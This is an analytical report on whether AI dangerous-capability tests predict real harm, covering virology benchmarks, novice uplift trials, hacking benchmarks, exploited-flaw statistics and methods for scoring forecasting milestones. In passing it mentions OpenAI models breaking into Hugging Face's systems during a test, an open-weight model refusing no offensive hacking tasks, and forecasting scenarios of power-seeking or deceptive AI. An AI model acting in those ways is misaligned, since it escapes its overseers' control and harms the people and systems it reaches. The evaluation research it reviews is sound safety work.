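The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests practical troubleshooting. Each question describes a problem with an experiment and lists four to ten statements about it. To get any credit, the test taker must select all the correct statements and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the experts it was compared with. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that the best model's score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025.

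Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer scores for 13 models with downloadable weights. The best of them, GLM-5.2, reached 56.4% on the text-only questions of a revised VCT. The strongest closed models are generally more capable, so they can probably do at least as well.

| Test | Comparison | Earlier result | Recent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | 25% by guessing | 81.6% (GPT-4, March 2024) | Largely saturated by June 2025 |
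| LAB-Bench | Human biologists | Very hard for models in 2024 | Models ahead on some parts, far weaker on the successor |
| VCT, all questions | 22.1% (experts) | 43.8% (o3, 2025) | – |
| VCT, text only | 21.1% (experts) | About twice the experts' score (o3, 2025) | 56.4% (GLM-5.2, November 2026) |

The scoring rule may exaggerate the gap between o3 and the experts. If a question has seven statements and someone judges each one independently, they need to judge about 81% of the statements correctly to get 22.1% of such questions completely right, and about 89% to get 43.8%. Doubling the score may therefore take only eight percentage points more accuracy on each statement. A strict rule is still reasonable for laboratory advice, where one wrong belief can ruin weeks of work.

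### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words. Some of it is physical, such as handling tiny volumes of liquid without contaminating them, and people usually learn it by practising beside somebody experienced. Other tacit knowledge could be written down but rarely is, such as which step of a published method tends to fail and what the failure looks like.

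In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) judged the VCT substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it asks about this second kind of know-how. VCT questions are meant to have no answer online and to matter for practical work with viruses. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz. LAB-Bench covers biology in general, and its troubleshooting part uses errors inserted into published instructions, so an attacker could look up the correct version.

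The VCT still does not measure physical skill or access to the money, equipment and premises that the work requires. Ho and Berg consider both gaps valid objections, though they think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill. Overall, they judge that a poor score is good evidence of low risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous".

The test questions also differ from those a beginner might ask. An expert wrote each one, so it already contains the relevant observations in the right vocabulary. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which observation matters, and may describe the problem so badly that even an excellent adviser would misdiagnose it.

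### From the model's score to the user's

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how people did on biology tasks with and without models. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program but were beginners in biology, did longer computer tasks with or without models. Most did only one task, and some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models were from the first half of 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

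Across the tests, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2% in this comparison. Beginners with models also beat experts on a similar test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but did worse than experts on one about general molecular biology, 25.3% to 32.5%. The best model working alone scored 49.2% on that last test. Models working alone did better than beginners with models on most of the tests, so people often lost some of the available help by asking badly or overruling good answers.

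In one task both groups received the key published paper, and the advantage of using models disappeared. The group without models scored 58.2% and the group with them 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper gave participants the help they would otherwise have needed from a model. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the task had other problems, including an omission from the participants' instructions. If it is right, much of the benefit of models comes from finding and explaining published information, which a determined attacker with more time might manage without AI.

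### Trials with written plans

Companies have also run trials in which participants plan a biological attack on paper and specialists score the plans, which is closer to the harm the companies worry about. In the best-known, Anthropic's May 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set five times as the level that would indicate significant additional risk. It considered the result low enough to keep risk acceptable but too high to rule out that the model had crossed the company's first weapons threshold, and released the model with stricter protections.

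Ho and Berg object that Anthropic did not explain where the fivefold threshold came from, publish the scoring guide or give the range of possible scores. The control group averaged 25%, so the threshold was 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached it. If scores can go higher, an outsider cannot tell what 25% means. Ho and Berg still think the precaution was largely justified, because the evidence could not settle the question either way.

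A multiple is also an odd way to set such a threshold. A model that raises a beginner's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 would meet a fivefold threshold, even though almost all beginners would still fail. Raising the chance from 25% to 60% would be far more alarming but wouldn't meet it.

Meta's trial of its model Llama 3 found no significant benefit for people with little or moderate training. Reflection AI ran a newer trial for the release of its model Beam in November 2026. Twenty people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for laboratory work with a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a more capable Chinese model. Specialists had listed 14 things a workable plan should contain, and one of these specialists graded the plans.

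The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Nobody worked with the internet alone for comparison, so the trial cannot support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives beginners material help. It can support the narrower claim that Beam was no more useful than a model already available, although 20 people is a very small sample even for that.

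The participant who scored 56 matters more than the averages, because an attack needs only one group to succeed. The typical beginner's failure is not very reassuring if one in ten makes substantial progress. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate of such scores anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory studies with beginners had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants received four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned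 to a group.

Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used harmless materials but together resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The companies' filters for dangerous biology questions were switched off, so refusals should have mattered less than they would for an ordinary user.

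| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The researchers had named the outcome in the first row in advance, but only nine people achieved it, four with models and five without. They added the estimate in the last row after seeing how few had finished. In the cell-growing task, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. The group with models also completed that task about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and more people in the group with models completed the step in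 21 of the 22 comparisons.

Models therefore seem to have helped people get started and get further, but there is no sign that they helped them finish. On the DNA task, models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to copy from a demonstration than from text. But the trial also weakens the usual argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it.

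Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rate for the core tasks, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the rate, from 12% with the internet to 27% with models. Models were already beating virologists on the VCT by then. The result was a good reason not to infer laboratory success from a test score.

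The trial is weaker evidence that models don't help. Its main interval runs from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to a rate more than two and a half times as high. If the true success rate with the internet is 6.6%, the top of the interval would mean about 17% succeed with a model. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people in either group finished.

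The models tested are also old. Claude Opus 4, one of the strongest available when the trial began, is now about a year and a half old, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have been the best way to describe a failed experiment. Newer models make fewer mistakes and people have had more practice with them, so the same trial could easily come out differently today, and the intervals from 2025 can't rule that out.

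### Should the tests be harder?

Luca Righetti, later one of the trial's senior authors, had asked for something similar in 2024. In Planned Obsolescence's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, he described how testers write harder tests as models pass the existing ones. When models do well on a biology exam, critics point out that anyone could have looked up the answers. Experts then write questions that a search engine can't answer, and models match PhD students on those too. Critics reply that knowing facts is different from fixing a failed experiment, so the experts write troubleshooting questions. Models in 2024 were still well below PhD level on these, but Righetti expected them to pass those as well, and the argument to move on to laboratory work.

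Righetti worried that models would pass every available test while decision makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards. If the models were dangerous by then, nobody would have a test ready to prove it.

He therefore wanted to start from a test that would convince people and work backwards. In his Planned Obsolescence essay, he imagined giving beginners $50,000 each, three months and a basic garage-style laboratory. They would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding a method and buying the equipment, and half would have an AI mentor. He also wanted people to agree beforehand on what result would justify action, but said he didn't know whether the threshold should be 5% of beginners succeeding or 50%.

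People who doubt the danger also want stronger tests. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for precise threat models and for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and warns against requiring tests that lack them.

The best reply is SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. It accepts that laboratory trials are stronger evidence than benchmarks, but argues that waiting for them has a drawback critics rarely consider. Developers release new models much faster than anyone can run a trial, so requiring one would leave most models unexamined. A badly designed trial can also mislead, because people may conclude there is no risk from a study too small to detect it. SecureBio makes the VCT and several similar tests, so it has an interest in defending benchmarks, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on that.

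Writing for METR (2026), Righetti recalled that preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, and that companies launched four leading models while it was running. Money was a smaller obstacle than many assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks save the most money later, when testers can run them on each new model for a fraction of the original cost.

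The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Righetti now proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean, and using benchmarks to assess models released between trials. SecureBio proposes nearly the same thing, and hopes to find "correlates of uplift", meaning cheap tests whose scores rise and fall with success in the laboratory. Righetti also wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

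His schedule only works if a company can tighten its safeguards after a trial finds that its model is dangerous. Developers who release weights can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, even if a trial six months later finds that it is dangerous. They therefore have much more reason than other developers to act on an ambiguous test without waiting for better evidence.

### What a decisive trial would look like

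Low scores on knowledge exams can still clear weaker models, but the leading models no longer score low. High scores on the VCT support the claim that a model can advise someone who already works in a laboratory and can describe a problem properly. Planning trials add evidence on whether people can get useful advice from a model, but a convincing plan may still fail in the laboratory. Only laboratory trials test whether beginners can put the advice into practice. The one large trial so far found modest help at best, and the models it tested are now out of date.

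A trial that finds no effect is convincing only if it was large enough to detect one. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. About 80 per group would be enough to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, the effect size Righetti mentions as an example. The Active Site trial had nearly 80 people per group, so repeating it with current models could detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

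A study of whether AI helps people make biological weapons should include people with expertise. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for beginners and will come first. SecureBio likewise expects that the first people to do harm will be those who could almost have managed it without AI. A biology graduate can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, so a finding that beginners gain little may not apply to graduates. METR agrees that studies of experts are necessary, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success at new research is harder to define.

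If both groups did well, that would also be alarming, because it would mean that the work is easier than people had hoped and that safeguards on AI are not the main way to prevent misuse. A trial should therefore report the success rate in each group as well as the ratio between them.

Even a large trial with one generation of models would not be enough to settle whether benchmarks predict danger, because it would show laboratory success at only one level of test scores. Researchers could instead compare three groups, one with the internet alone, one with an older model and one with a current model that scores much higher on the VCT. METR points out that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place, though each extra group needs its own people. If success rose clearly with the VCT score, developers could use the test as an early warning between trials. If the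 newer model's users did no better than the older one's, even a score far above the experts' would no longer be a useful sign of danger.

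## Whether hacking tests predict real attacks

Unlike in biology, researchers can compare hacking test results with a long record of real incidents. Several organisations keep public lists of software flaws and of the ones attackers have used. If high test scores predict more attacks, those lists should eventually show an increase.

### Puzzles, practice networks and real software

The cheapest hacking tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, which human hackers also solve in competitions. The organiser hides a short piece of text, the "flag", in a deliberately flawed system, and the player must break in and read it. *Cybench* (2024) collected 40 professional-level puzzles from four such competitions. AISI, the UK government's testing body, has 96 similar tasks at four difficulty levels. The easiest suit a technical person who has never worked in security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest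 usually require someone with ten years' experience.

Each puzzle in a hacking test isolates one skill, and the player knows there is a way in. A real intruder often has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, without knowing whether any given machine has a usable flaw.

AISI built simulated company networks to test whether models can attack them. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. These networks are easier targets than most real ones because the model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that a model that succeeds can attack small, weakly defended networks once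 someone has given it access.

Other tests use flaws in real software. Discovering a flaw is different from exploiting it, which means working out how to make the software misbehave in a way that helps an attacker. The benchmark CyberGym tests little of a model's ability to discover flaws, because it gives the model a description of each of its 1,507 flaws, all of which people had already found. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code still has room for the best models to improve.

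Testers can instead let a model search software in current use, but then nobody knows how many flaws there are to find. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model may have been no better than earlier tools, as curl's lead maintainer suspected, or there may have been little left to find.

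### How quickly models outgrew the tests

No model could solve any of AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but about a year later the puzzles were nearly useless for ranking the best models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved five of the six every time.

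For these results on its longest tasks, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task horizon for them. But attackers decide for themselves how many tokens to use. In a separate study summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the task horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its limit rose from two million to ten million tokens.

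The simulated networks were supposed to be the harder replacement, but models completed them within a few months. When AISI published its first results early in 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about half the steps of The Last Ones. In April, Mythos Preview took over that whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI pointed out that it had got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, the newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

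By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones, the easier of AISI's two network tests, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it had never completed the harder one, Cooling Tower. AISI expects that networks without active defences will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, so it is now adding them.

Saturated tests can also make unequal models look alike. After GPT-5.5 came out, some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, because the two models scored similarly. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and that scores on many of the benchmarks were close to the maximum. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including the newer and harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym, into a single scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval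 from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The highest possible score on a hacking test isn't always 100%. ExploitGym requires a model to use each flaw to run code of the model's choosing, but estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. A model that scores 60% may therefore already be near the maximum.

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered those tests "totally saturated". His firm sells simulated attacks, so he has a reason to call static tests useless, but AISI had much the same experience.

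Human hacking competitions stay difficult for longer than fixed tests because their organisers keep writing new puzzles. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in one of the year's hardest events, where it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human field. That was impressive for a general-purpose model, but the event tested it on puzzles rather than real attacks.

### Twice as many flaws, and how many attackers use

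Publicly known software flaws usually get an entry in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. According to the firm, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

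If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, attackers are exploiting twice as many flaws. At 1.4%, the 2025 total would include about 670 exploited flaws and the November 2026 total about 1,400.

The share has been stable only within 2026. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) calculates it by dividing the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws by the number of new catalogue entries in the same period. The share fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, about 1.8% of that year's catalogue entries.

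Direct counts of exploited flaws are more useful than the share. Greig's *Google* (2026), an article for The Record, gives the figures from Google's threat analysts, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts additions to the US government's list. The last column below compares the daily rate so far in 2026 with that in 2025.

| Count | 2025 | 2026 so far | Change in daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
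| All recorded flaws, CVE.ICU | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | +134% |
| Exploited flaws, Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | +67% |
| Exploited flaws, US government list | 224 by 27 November | 324 by 27 November | +45% |
| Exploited flaws, VulnCheck | 884 | 495 by the end of June | +13% |

All three lists show attackers exploiting more flaws than in 2025, but the number of recorded flaws has risen much more. The lists use different standards of evidence, and VulnCheck's figure ends before the busiest months.

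The number of recorded flaws can rise without any change in danger. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that some organisations have been adding old flaws to the catalogue. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. If researchers record 50,000 flaws that no attacker would ever have used, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit falls without making anyone safer.

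Counts of exploited flaws are incomplete for recent months. Among the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, so many of the flaws published in October that attackers will eventually use are probably not on any list yet. The lists also count a flaw once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, so even a complete list wouldn't measure the damage.

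### Defenders have the same models

Much of the rise in recorded flaws comes from software makers and researchers who look for flaws to fix. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. Once Microsoft fixes a flaw, attackers can use it only against customers who haven't installed the update.

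A rise in recorded flaws can mean that software is getting safer, even though it confirms that models are good at finding weaknesses. It is also an imperfect measure of the models' skill. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

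Flaws that defenders find with AI don't seem to be unusually dangerous. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%). But the sample includes only flaws that somebody reported and credited to AI. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI keeps it secret, so the figure can't show how useful AI is to criminals.

Publishing a fix for a flaw also carries a risk, because it can help attackers work out what was wrong. In February 2026, a company disclosed a serious flaw that an AI agent had found in its remote-access software. Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days and five more groups within a week. The analysts attribute the rise in exploited flaws mainly to attackers making faster use of flaws that are already public, and think AI may be making this easier.

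Many organisations fix flaws too slowly to keep up with attackers. A security adviser quoted by Carrier Management (2026) puts the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw at 24 hours, down from 72 hours in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the median time organisations take to install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). VulnCheck's median time to exploitation has also fallen, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. It is much longer than 24 hours, probably because VulnCheck's list includes flaws that attackers first used months or years after publication.

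Attackers and defenders can use the same model, but defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and get every customer to install it, while an attacker needs only one customer who hasn't installed it. The model could therefore help attackers more than defenders, even if defenders find most of the flaws first.

### How long until anyone can download the ability

Anthropic initially gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. A developer can't restrict access this way once anyone can download a model's weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that evaluators gave it.

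AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the puzzles as a model released four months earlier, and matched one released just under seven months earlier on the simulated networks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch AI used different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily widened again.

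Cost is unlikely to stop many attackers from using these models. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

When a restricted model reaches a milestone, defenders can roughly estimate when other people will have the same ability. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026. If open models stay six months behind the best closed ones, one of them should have had comparable skill by about October. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so if open models stay six months behind the trend instead, they will need about 13 months to match it, until May 2027. AISI warns that its estimate of the gap can't show whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's sudden jump.

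A delay of several months gives most organisations time to install a fix that already exists. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* undervalues that delay when it concludes from the small gap that restricting access no longer achieves much. Producing the fixes may be the slower step. Anthropic reported in May that Claude had produced more than 23,000 findings, but by 9 November VulnCheck could credit the company with only 442 catalogue entries. Some findings won't be distinct flaws, but many real flaws probably still need fixes.

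Open models can already give attackers serious help. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Users who install every update on the day it arrives would still have been exposed.

### Which tests gave warning

The expert puzzles gave the earliest warning. Models began to solve them about a year before any model completed a simulated network, and about 15 months before OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a hacking test in July 2026. Puzzle scores alone showed that models were becoming skilled, but not when they would be able to combine those skills into a whole attack.

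The results from simulated networks were a much more specific warning, and they came about three months before the break-in. If anything, they understated the danger. AISI had claimed only that models could attack weakly defended networks, whereas Hugging Face had defenders, who detected and contained the intrusion. The models that broke in were also newer than the ones AISI had reported on, and one was a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model. Three months may be enough to tighten monitoring and install overdue updates, but it is too short to replace old systems.

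ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out after Mythos Preview already had the skill they test, so they were too late to warn of it. They could still give useful warning about open models, which have not caught up yet.

No test has predicted how much harm criminals would do. Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, but the counts don't separate the effect of AI from other causes, and they don't measure losses. To predict how many more attacks a hospital will face, a tester would also need to know who wants to attack it and how quickly it installs updates, which these tests don't measure.

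## How forecasters choose and score milestones

Records of real attacks let researchers check whether hacking tests predict harm. Nobody has such a record for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to judge in advance which milestones are worth watching for. They can map which advances would make others possible, or ask people how much a milestone would change their estimate of the risk and calculate a score from the answers.

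### Mapping which advances enable others

The "canaries" of Cremer and Whittlestone come from a map of this kind. Their method starts from an event that somebody already considers important, and it has three steps:

1. Experts name milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine-learning researchers for milestones towards human-level AI, because that question lies outside their daily work. It is better to ask them what their current methods can't do, and to ask psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone.
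2. The experts connect each milestone by arrows to those it would help to reach. They argue about the draft and vote if they can't agree.
3. They pick out the canaries. A milestone qualifies if it has many outgoing arrows, or if it is a bottleneck, meaning that no other route leads to some important later milestone.

Suppose the event is cheap and effective manipulation of elections. The organisers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. If the interviewees said that voters leave a chat once they notice they are talking to a bot, language specialists would map the advances that could make bots more convincing. If they found that many of these advances depend on sentiment analysis (recognising the mood of a piece of writing), regulators would then watch that field.

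A second illustration uses real interviews with 25 experts, from fields such as computer science and neuroscience, about the main limitations of machine learning. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and found three candidate canaries: breaking a scene down into reusable parts, flexible memory, and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as another agent's intentions. For example, they drew an arrow from flexible memory to continual learning, because a system that keeps learning must be able to find and change what it stored earlier. They drew another from flexible memory to planning actions whose benefits come much later, because the system has to remember what it did.

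A map like this lets critics dispute a single arrow instead of a whole forecast. But ranking milestones by their number of arrows is unreliable, because the count depends on how experts divide the milestones. Splitting planning into four milestones, for example, would give flexible memory three more arrows even though nothing about AI had changed. Cremer and Whittlestone expect new research to add connections and create new canaries. They also accept that a good map might speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on, and that very rapid progress might follow some canaries, leaving little time to prepare.

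The map also contains no probabilities, so it can't show which milestones would change anyone's view of the danger.

### From an interview to a written question

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, adds probabilities to the milestones. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches at events that would make a final outcome more or less likely. The final outcome in this study was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000.

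The researchers began by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then looked for events that they considered at least 10% likely by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise their estimate a lot. They chose the best event, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 for an idea that led to one of the most valuable questions.

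A separate team turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions with written resolution criteria, although it left a few unfinished. One interviewee had imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives in some administrative matter. The team turned this into five possible events, any of which would count if it happened in at least one country by 2030. For example, AI systems might prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.

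Exact thresholds prevent disputes later, but events that nobody had in mind can meet them. Another of the five is that AI systems block 1% of a country's population from accessing a significant part of their money for a year. McCaslin and colleagues mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime, which is about 1.2% of the population if each account belonged to a different person. Most of those freezes were probably much shorter than a year, but strict fraud-detection software could come close to meeting a criterion that the interviewee had meant as a warning of disaster.

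To cut down the list, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five people who knew the worried experts' views well ranked the questions on their behalf. The researchers kept 11 questions, mostly ones with high ratings, but also two drawn at random from the bottom half. They then added two popular Metaculus questions, for a total of 13.

In July 2023, the same eight superforecasters rated all 13 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each rated three or six of them. The superforecasters later rated another eight popular questions from forecasting sites and two that came from the interviews but had been filtered out.

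The filter worked poorly. One of the two questions it had removed later received the superforecasters' highest score, and one of the two questions picked at random from the bottom half received the experts' second-highest score among questions for 2030. A minute is very little time to judge how an event several years away would change the chance of another one decades later.

### The formula

Let *p* be a forecaster's current estimate of the final outcome and *c* the chance of the event in question. Let *p₁* be the estimate if the event happens and *p₀* the estimate if it doesn't. Forecasters give the first three numbers, and the fourth follows from them, because the two possible estimates must average out to the current one:

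p₀ = (p − c × p₁) ÷ (1 − c).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a new forecast q is from the old forecast p:

D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is zero if the forecast stays the same, and for small changes it grows with the square of the change. If the new forecast is correct, D is how much a forecaster can expect their score to improve by switching to it, under the standard logarithmic scoring rule.

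The entropy of the current forecast measures how much uncertainty there is to remove:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is also the most that any answer could be worth on average, which is what a forecaster would gain from being told outright whether the outcome will happen. The score divides the expected gain by this maximum:

score = [c × D(p₁‖p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀‖p)] ÷ H(p).

A score of 100% would mean that the answer settles whether the outcome will happen, and a score of 0% would mean that neither answer would change the forecast. Dividing by the entropy makes it fairer to compare people who start from very different estimates, since someone who is almost certain has little left to learn.

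Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%. Event A has a 40% chance of happening and would raise that estimate to 1.1%, while event B has a 10% chance but would raise it to 5%.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate if it happens | 1.1% | 5% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.93% | 0.56% |
| Divergence if it happens | 0.000049 | 0.0413 |
| Divergence if it doesn't | 0.000023 | 0.0012 |
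| Expected divergence | 0.000033 | 0.0052 |
| Entropy of the 1% estimate | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Score | about 0.06% | about 9% |

Event B is a quarter as likely as A but about 150 times as informative. Still, B probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the forecaster's estimate will fall only from 1% to 0.56%.

A likely event can't raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk by much. An event with a 40% chance can raise it at most 2.5-fold, because a larger increase would make the risk in that branch alone exceed the total. An event with a 95% chance can raise it by only about 5%, although the event's failure to happen could still be very informative. The score therefore applies to a question at a particular time, and a milestone can lose most of its value before AI reaches it if forecasters come to expect it.

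### What the forecasters found informative

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table gives their average scores for 11 events and the factor by which each event would multiply their estimate.

| Event and deadline | Superforecasters' score | Risk multiplied by | Experts' score | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
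| AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34% | 23.2 | – | – |
| AI systems restrict many people's rights (2030) | 3.55% | 13.4 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 1.2 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
| Extinction-level pathogens are feasible (2030) | 1.37% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 0.8 |
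| A top laboratory's AI proves deceptive after a costly incident (2030) | 0.98% | 3.2 | 0.85% | 1.1 |
| AI investment is high and indicators of safety are poor (2070) | 0.54% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 4.2 |
| No aligned general AI exists (2070) | 0.37% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 1.5 |
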